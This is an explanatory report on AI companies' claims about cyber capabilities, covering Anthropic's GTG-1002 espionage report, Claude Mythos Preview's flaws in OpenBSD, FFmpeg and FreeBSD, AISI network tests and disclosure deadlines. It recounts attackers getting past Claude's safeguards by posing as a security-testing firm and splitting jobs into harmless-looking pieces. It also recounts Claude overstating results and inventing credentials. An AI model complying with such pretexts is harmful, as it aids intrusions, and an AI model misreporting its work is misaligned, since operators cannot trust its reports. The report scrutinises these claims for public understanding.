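# How AI companies announce dangerous security capabilities, and how security officials and cryptographers respond

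## The kinds of claim, the basic cryptography and the official bodies

Since November 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, have announced that their models can find flaws in widely used software, carry out large parts of a break-in, and weaken the mathematics behind encryption. Such a public statement is a capability claim. Some claims came with code that anybody could run, but others came with little more than the company's word, because attackers could have used the missing details as instructions. Security agencies, independent researchers and cryptographers (the people who design ciphers and try to break them) then had to decide how much to believe. The first claim was Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that attackers ran with its model. The claims were still coming on 4 December 2026, and US agencies were warning of unpublished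 discoveries.

### Five kinds of claim

Headlines tend to run these announcements together, though they need quite different evidence.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that affects its security, and an exploit is a working method of using one to break in. To check a claim to have found either, an outsider needs the affected version of the program and an input that makes it misbehave. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and its counts for 2 November 2026 show a large gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed. The models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without that outside check, and had patched 629 of the flaws as far as the company knew. These are the company's own figures, but anyone can read part of the list.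 One public entry describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections. The flaw let an attacker forge a certificate for any website. For undisclosed flaws, the dashboard gives only a digital fingerprint, which readers can use to check the details once they are published.

An outsider cannot rerun an attack that was observed in the wild, such as the one in Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025. To check the report, they would want traces of the intrusion, such as network addresses and malicious files, and ideally a victim willing to confirm it. Even that evidence would not show how much of the work was done by the model and how much by its human operators. That information is in the company's records of the conversations with the model.

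A weakness in an algorithm is a fault in its mathematics, so every program that implements the algorithm correctly has the same weakness. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced one in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. To check such a claim, an outsider needs a full description of the attack and, if the attack is practical to run, code that recovers a secret key. Cryptography Engineering (2026), an independent cryptographer's blog, called checking "extremely easy" in the HAWK case for this reason. When an attack is faster than its predecessors but still far too slow to run, somebody has to read the analysis line by line. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent nearly a month checking another result in the same announcement this way.

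Another kind of claim is a test score. CryptanalysisBench, released in July 2026, contains 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier, and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. Reproducing such a score requires the tasks, the scoring rules, access to the same model, and knowledge of the tools, number of attempts and computing time it was given. Anthropic helped build the test with several universities, which is a reason to have outsiders rerun it. Even a reproduced score doesn't show how well the tasks represent the systems an attacker would face.

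The last kind of claim is a declaration that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defines in its own safety policy and that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it placed a model at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. Such a declaration depends more on judgement than on measurement. To assess it, an outsider needs the definition as it stood before testing, the test results, and the reasoning that connects the two. Access to the model in the state the company tested would help further.

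### Ciphers, keys and signatures

The oldest arrangement in cryptography is the symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share one secret key that both encrypts and decrypts the message. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a US standard since 2001, is the symmetric cipher used almost everywhere. It scrambles a block of data by repeating a fairly simple operation, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key. Since nobody can make progress against the full cipher, researchers attack versions with some rounds removed, which gives a rough idea of the safety margin. Anthropic's second result of July 2026 was an attack of this kind, on 7 of the 10 rounds. The reduced and full versions are easily confused. Metz wrote in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that the algorithm in question had no real-world use, which is true only of the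 7-round version.

Symmetric ciphers require a shared key, but two strangers on the internet don't have one, or a safe channel over which to agree on one. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each person a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt.

RSA, the older of the two public-key families that protect most of today's internet, gets this from multiplication. The key's owner chooses two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. To send the message 7, a stranger computes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The owner raises 13 to the power 27 and divides by 55, which leaves the original message, 7, as the remainder. To find the private number, 27, the owner subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results,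 4 × 10 = 40. The private number is the one that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 40, as 3 × 27 = 81 does. Anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. Splitting 55 is easy, but the common form of RSA uses a product of 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal ones, and nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to split such a number in any useful time.

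Running the same procedure in reverse produces a digital signature. The owner raises the message, 7, to the private power 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 28. Anyone can then cube 28, divide by 55, get a remainder of 7, and conclude that the holder of the private key approved the message. Real systems add padding and other precautions, without which this toy version would be unsafe even with large primes. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks a signature to verify the site's identity, agrees on a fresh secret key with the site, and then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher such as AES.

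Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other family, replaces multiplication with a rule for "adding" points on a curve. The method adds a public starting point to itself *s* times. A computer can calculate the end point quickly from *s*, even when *s* is extremely large, but recovering *s* from the end point is hard. The keys are much shorter than RSA's, which is why phones and messaging apps tend to use them.

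A large quantum computer, a machine that exploits the physics of very small particles, would break both families. No such machine exists, and estimates of when one will arrive range from the end of this decade to never. In August 2024 the US standards body NIST published replacements that should resist it, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Such schemes are called post-quantum cryptography and run on ordinary computers.

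ML-KEM and ML-DSA are both based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the crossings on graph paper, but it can have hundreds of dimensions. On graph paper, it is easy to find the crossing nearest to a given dot. In hundreds of dimensions, no known method can find the nearest point in reasonable time for someone who knows only a set of long, slanting steps between the grid's points. Someone who knows short steps at nearly right angles to each other can find it easily, so those steps can serve as a private key. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a closely related problem, which is to solve a long list of equations in which every answer is slightly off. School algebra would solve the equations if the answers were exact, but each step of the algebra magnifies the errors until they obscure the solution.

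The two standards keep keys small by using structured lattices, in which a fixed rule generates the whole grid from a short list of numbers. This regularity also makes them fast, but it may give attackers a weakness to exploit, and cryptographers disagree about how serious that risk is. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), written by a cryptographer who has long criticised the way these schemes reach the market, argues for running an elliptic-curve scheme alongside ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. Those it argues against consider the risk modest and ML-KEM fit to use alone.

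### What an attack costs

Cryptographers measure the work of an attack in powers of two. An attack of 2⁴⁰ steps takes about a trillion steps, and each further "bit" doubles the work. Anthropic put the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK at 2³⁸ steps, where experts had previously expected 2⁶⁴. Lowering the exponent by 26 divides the work by 67 million. At a billion steps a second, 2³⁸ steps take under five minutes and 2⁶⁴ take 585 years. A million such machines could do 2⁶⁴ steps in about five hours, so 64 bits was never much protection against a determined state. The same machines would need some 10¹⁶ years for 2¹²⁸ steps, a usual target for real systems. What counts as a step varies from attack to attack, so these times are only a guide. An attack can also require a lot of data. The attack on 7-round AES needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to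 encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

A concrete figure like 2³⁸ measures the work an attack takes at one particular key size. An asymptotic figure describes how that work grows as keys get longer. An attack can be a major advance by one measure and not by the other. Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of length *n*, and someone finds a new one that takes n²⁰. The scheme is broken in asymptotic terms, because the new attack runs in polynomial time and the old one took exponential time. Yet at *n* = 128 the new attack takes 2¹⁴⁰ steps, more than the old one's 2¹²⁸. At *n* = 256 it takes 2¹⁶⁰ steps, far fewer than the old one's 2²⁵⁶. The HAWK attack, by contrast, did serious concrete damage but still takes exponential time. Longer keys would restore the lost security, but HAWK would lose the compactness that made it attractive.

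Assurances of safety can have the same gap. Supporters of lattice schemes often cite a theorem that breaking randomly chosen keys is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a lattice problem. The cr.yp.to blog objects that the theorem is asymptotic. The best complete proof it identifies needs lattices of more than 10,000 dimensions, while the largest in ML-KEM has 1,024. The blog also recalls a 2010 proposal that estimated breaking a 256-dimensional lattice would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. A series of papers each lowered that estimate by a few bits, and designers moved to much larger dimensions. The blog is a party to an ongoing dispute, but its distinction between asymptotic results and results for the sizes actually used is standard.

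An attack that nobody can carry out yet still matters for today's encrypted traffic, because a spy agency can record the traffic now and read it once a quantum computer or a better algorithm is available. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) stated in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic for this purpose, but its release gave no example. Medical files and diplomatic cables can stay sensitive for decades, so the ciphers protecting them need to change well before such an attack becomes possible. Signatures are less exposed, because a forgery made in 2035 cannot affect a check that a browser completed in 2026. The exception is hardware that will still be running in 2035 and relies on a signature scheme its owner cannot replace.

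### How researchers disclose a software flaw

The established practice for reporting software flaws is coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, and both sides know the date when it will be made public. The date is set because vendors used to be slow to fix flaws. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, credited its deadlines with speeding up fixes. It reported that vendors had fixed 96.9% of its findings on time and that only 60 flaws had become public without a patch.

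Organisations have never agreed on how long the deadline should be. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of CERT/CC, a long-established US coordination centre, sets it at 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero's 2021 rule, which Willis (2025) summarised as "90+30", gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 to install the fix. Since July 2025 the team has also announced the existence of its reports within about a week of sending them. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists a macOS report that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027, but gives no technical detail.

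AI has upset these timetables. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) wrote that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in targets that once yielded a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team therefore dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026, and will cut its 90-day limit to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports from 1 January 2027. The company expects that if one model can find a bug, another soon will. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details, a pause that Silvanovich considers pointless.

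The security researcher Marcus Hutchins doubts that the repairs can keep up, and expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches against 5,087 reports, which gives him some support, although patches always trail reports. Both CERT/CC and Anthropic allow more time when the fault lies in a shared standard. A broken algorithm is the extreme case, since no single vendor can patch it.

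### The official bodies

Several government bodies appear repeatedly in the reactions to these claims. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the open competitions that produce standards such as AES and ML-KEM. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is the companies' main government contact for this testing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power grids and hospitals defend their networks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president and coordinates policy among the agencies.

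Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public and industry. It wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 for moving to post-quantum cryptography and to finish the move by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The UK AI Security Institute, a separate government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) protects government networks and publishes its own recommendations on which algorithms to use.

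The NSA has two jobs. It sets the cryptographic requirements for national security systems, the networks that serve intelligence, the military and other sensitive government work. It also gathers foreign intelligence by intercepting communications, which means defeating other people's encryption. The agency describes its field as "the art and science of making and breaking codes". Britain has a similar arrangement, because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. If an AI company reports a new weakness to the NSA, the agency can warn potential victims, and it can also use the weakness against foreign targets. When the NSA urges everyone to change ciphers, its advice carries extra weight because it knows things it will not publish, but outsiders cannot check them.

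## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to attack companies and government agencies, and that the model had done most of the work. The company's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002. People disagreed about how much Claude had done alone and how anyone outside the company could tell, but few doubted that somebody had misused it.

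### What Anthropic said happened

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but its investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. They had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

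The hackers worked through Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs over many steps. They built a framework around it that split each operation into small jobs that looked harmless individually, and they told the model it was helping a security firm test defences. According to Anthropic, Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In a shorter web post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made four to six such decisions per campaign.

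Headlines repeated Anthropic's estimate that the model had carried out 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not publish the calculation or say what it was counting. The report gives times for two examples. In one, the model works for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model works for two to six hours and the human for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, while Anthropic put human effort across the campaign at 10% to 20%. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, later told Congress that the percentage referred to "tasks". Counting tasks is different from measuring time or effort, since one task might be a routine scan and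 another the decision to break into a government agency.

Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic made a mistake too, originally writing in its web post that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak. On 14 November it changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which agrees with the full report. The mistake mattered because Anthropic had argued that the tempo "proves" the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary script can manage it, so the speed is good evidence of automation but rather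 weak evidence that the model was making the decisions.

### The missing indicators

Reports on intrusions often include indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own systems, but Anthropic's report had none. It also left out the targets' names, how the company discovered the attack and how it identified the hackers, as the New York Times pointed out in an article republished by The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

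Security researchers criticized the report at once. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them, and he found nothing in the report that they could act on. The Stack quoted a consultant, "Kostas T", who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. BleepingComputer had sent Anthropic technical questions and received no answer.

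Anthropic agreed with Beaumont that the tools were ordinary. It wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new technique. Beaumont concluded that existing defences should still work, while Anthropic argued that if common tools and a commercial model are enough, many less skilled groups could soon run similar campaigns. Both could be right, in which case defenders would face familiar attacks in much greater numbers.

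The charge that Anthropic overstated the operation's autonomy is stronger, and some of the best evidence for it came from Anthropic's own staff. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that humans had done it. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That is a large and frightening saving in labour, but humans had a bigger role in Klein's account than in the web post, which described a cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

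Others thought the account credible while sharing some of these doubts. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cyber agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the New York Times that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, although people still ran key elements. Researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework around a public version of ChatGPT and used it to automate much of a ransomware attack. Their work shows that what Anthropic described was feasible, but it doesn't establish that GTG-1002 did it.

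Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled by the hackers' choice of Claude. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model and that using Claude made detection likely, so perhaps the hackers wanted the US government to notice. Her suggestion is speculative, and it fits poorly with Graham's testimony that they used many accounts and a concealed network to hide. He thought they had probably picked Claude because it was good at coding.

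### What the company's records can support

Anthropic shared its indicators privately. Klein said the company gave them to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, and had not wanted to give them to the general public. A recipient could perhaps use them to confirm an intrusion, but not Claude's part in it, which only Anthropic's logs record.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's word, which is more credible on some points than on others. Anthropic is well placed to know that somebody used its accounts to run attacks, since it has the instructions and the model's replies. It also had to admit that its safeguards had failed, which is some reason to believe it, though critics thought the publicity was worth the embarrassment.

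It is harder to tell from the logs whether the break-ins succeeded. Claude claimed successes it had not had, so its statement that a password worked is poor evidence. Stolen data passing through the model would be much better evidence, and Anthropic described the model processing large amounts of it. Confirmation from a victim would be better still. Anthropic had notified victims, but its report included no statement from any of them and no explanation of how the investigators had validated the handful of successes.

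The 80% to 90% figure is even weaker. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. If the operators wrote code by hand, tested a password themselves or used another company's model, the logs would not include it, so Anthropic could not know the total needed to calculate the percentage. Anthropic could have used its logs to report a narrower figure, such as the share of recorded actions that Claude took without a new human instruction. An outside auditor with access to the same records could then recount it. Anthropic instead made a broader claim, suggesting that the case "likely reflects" how attackers use other companies' models too, which its logs do not cover.

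To support the attribution to China, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and a list of targets that fitted the presumed goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham testified that they also took lunch breaks. These habits are suggestive, but much of East Asia works the same hours, and a careful impostor could copy them. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the addresses that would have let other security firms test it. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

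### Congress and Beijing

Congress mostly took the report as established fact. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen from the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, as Axios first reported in *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). According to CyberScoop, they commended the company for disclosing the campaign. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025) repeated the 80% to 90% figure and fairly included the model's fabrications, but cited only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article about it. In their press release, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the chairmen were more careful than Anthropic had been, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline.

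Some of that care had gone by the hearing on 17 December, where Graham testified for the company. The House Homeland Security Committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), records Josh Brecheen, one of the chairmen, saying that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction" and that "the proof of concept is there". In his written statement for the hearing, Graham said the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator". He testified under oath, which gives weight to what he reported from the company's records but adds less to his estimate, since an honest witness can still get the percentage wrong.

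CyberScoop also overstated the number of breaches, writing that the group had used Claude to "breach" at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and got into a few. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training company SANS, Lee described the campaign as "something that actually happened" and wrote that it had "approximately 30 US targets". Graham, however, had testified that the targets were systems belonging to foreign governments and global companies.

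A finding by a security agency would have been stronger evidence than a congressional letter, because intelligence services can compare an attacker's infrastructure with records that no company has. Anthropic said that it had coordinated with "authorities", but it did not name them or report what they had concluded. US agencies do sometimes back similar accusations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, including Claude. That advisory was about copying AI models, so it is not evidence for or against Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002.

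The day after the announcement, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that he was not familiar with the report, condemned "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Beijing regularly rejects such accusations, so an outsider can learn very little from the denial. But Beaumont, who had no interest in defending China, also complained about the lack of evidence that day.

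### Later reports of AI-assisted intrusions

Earlier in November 2025, Microsoft had reported that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI much more in cyberattacks on the United States. Anthropic's new claim was that a model had done most of the work in an operation. The main later evidence for this also comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes a Russian espionage operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work". Other cases, summarised in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking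 campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, involved two Chinese undergraduates and a lone hacktivist. Anthropic concluded that the methods it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. If so, GTG-1002 was an early example of something now fairly common, and the sceptics who saw it as mainly hype look less persuasive than before.

All these cases, though, still rest on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The newer report addresses part of Beaumont's complaint with sections for indicators of compromise. One case also has some outside support. Microsoft had already published its own account, in July 2026, of a method that the Russian operator used to steal data and deliver malicious software. However, Anthropic cited Microsoft for the method, not for how much of the work AI had done. None of this confirms the 80% to 90% figure for 2025.

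Anthropic has slightly softened its description of the hackers. It had attributed the group to China with "high confidence", but its 2026 report calls the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may just be house style, because the company uses "suspected" of other state groups in the same report. More importantly for the attribution, Anthropic now believes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack, because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a state's resources. In December 2025 Graham had listed the hackers' "sophisticated obfuscation infrastructure" among the reasons for blaming China. By the company's later reasoning, that sophistication is weak evidence, and the case against China depends on the choice of targets, the working hours and the technical overlaps that Anthropic has described but not published.

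## Claude Mythos Preview and its unpublished vulnerabilities, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing attacks that use them. The company reported thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anyone with the details of a software flaw can check it, whereas outsiders had no way to rerun the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. But maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest until they were patched, so the public could not yet check most of them.

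### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan for selected organisations to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

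Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, with at least one in each of the major operating systems and browsers. Logan Graham gave a higher figure in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), saying the model could find "tens of thousands". His figure seems to describe the model's capability, not vulnerabilities it had already found. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

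On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it introduced three tiers of access for vetted security professionals and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them.

### How the search worked

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the testing method in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. They ran hundreds of copies of the model and gave each a different file so that they would not all find the same bug, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, guessed at a weakness, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report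 with a demonstration of the flaw. Another copy then filtered out reports that were technically correct but trivial.

Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues described were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. A standard tool detects these errors very reliably, so a false report is easy to catch. The model also reported many logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. No such tool exists for logic errors, and the researchers acknowledged that they were harder to validate.

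The larger advance was in writing exploits. The researchers had both models attack known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. According to a footnote, the target was a test version without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a malicious page, so these exploits alone would not have taken over anybody's computer. Mythos Preview also failed to remotely exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws it found, even after several thousand scans. Its successful Linux attacks started from an ordinary user's account on the same computer and gained full control of the machine.

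### Three flaws explained and thousands kept secret

Carlini and colleagues explained three newly discovered flaws in detail. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. If one report closed the only gap on the list and also required a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and crash.

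That combination can occur only because OpenBSD stores these positions as 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum. If an attacker places the start of the stretch about 2³¹ bytes from its proper position, both comparisons give the wrong answer, placing the start below the gap and also above everything received so far, and the machine crashes. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

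The second flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 to mark a position in the picture that belongs to no slice. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them gets the same number, which makes FFmpeg write outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

FreeBSD, another operating system, had a much more dangerous flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Its file-sharing server copied data from incoming messages into a 96-byte space, but its only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. The excess data overwrote neighbouring memory, so an attacker anywhere on the internet could take complete control of the server without a password. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it in several hours, with no human help after the first request.

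These examples show that the model could find real flaws that people had missed for decades, and that at least one was severe. They don't show how many of the thousands of others were equally serious. The post also describes two sophisticated Linux exploits, but those used old, patched flaws that someone else had discovered. Anthropic had given the model 100 known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues noted that the model referred to published exploitation guides in a few cases, though they doubted that memory explained the results.

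Anthropic described a fourth new flaw, in a program it did not name that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server. The flaw let one of those machines write into the host's memory. Anthropic's later public list includes a flaw of this kind in Firecracker, which does this job, but it is unclear from the list whether it is the same one.

Anthropic published 15 hashes for some of the secret findings. Each hash is a digital fingerprint of a document that Anthropic promised to release later. Some findings have two hashes, one for the report and one for the exploit, so the 15 cover about 12 findings, including attacks on browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. Three of the hashes cover flaws in cryptography libraries. These flaws were mistakes in programs that implement ciphers, while the weaknesses that Anthropic found with the same model and announced in July were in the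 algorithms themselves. The hashes can establish that Anthropic had certain files in April, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files "could be empty". Anthropic allowed itself up to 135 days after reporting each flaw to release the matching document, and by 17 July it had not replaced any of the 15 hashes with documents.

Anthropic estimated the severity of the unpublished flaws from a sample of 198 of the model's reports, which security contractors it had hired checked by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the reports and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that, if the rest were similar, it had more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. It did not explain in its post how it chose the 198 reports, so an outsider could not judge whether they were typical.

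### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the model, which makes its results the best independent evidence from April. The tests measured the model's ability to attack a network, so they do not verify Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities.

The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview got stuck on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this result is little evidence of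 the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it failed in the ordinary computer systems that came first.

AISI also set shorter puzzles that test one skill at a time. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of these before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* found that Mythos Preview scored broadly the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on easier puzzles. Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly in sustaining a long attack.

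The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it a way into the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

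In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version tested in April. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The newer version's 3 completions in 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower" are better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview's result about a month later.

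### What the maintainers found

Software makers can check a reported flaw before it is published because they receive the details and know the code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave the strongest support for Anthropic's claim. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that an early version of the model identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The same collaboration had earlier produced 22 security fixes with Opus 4.6. Mozilla was not a disinterested judge, since it worked with Anthropic on the project, but it had little reason to invent defects in its own browser.

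Mozilla had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, but Mythos found more bugs, and found them faster. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was optimistic because he thought the number of such defects was finite, so defenders might eventually find them all.

The results were very different for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of the five vulnerabilities the model reported, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability that the maintainers rated as low severity, according to *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability* (2026), a guide to a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In the post itself, *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg stressed that the vulnerability was "singular".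 He called the attention around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

One project can't establish how good the model is, and curl may have had fewer flaws left to find than a web browser. But some of the five vulnerabilities the model reported in curl were false alarms, which shows that unverified totals can overstate how many real flaws it finds.

### Whether weaker models could find the same flaws

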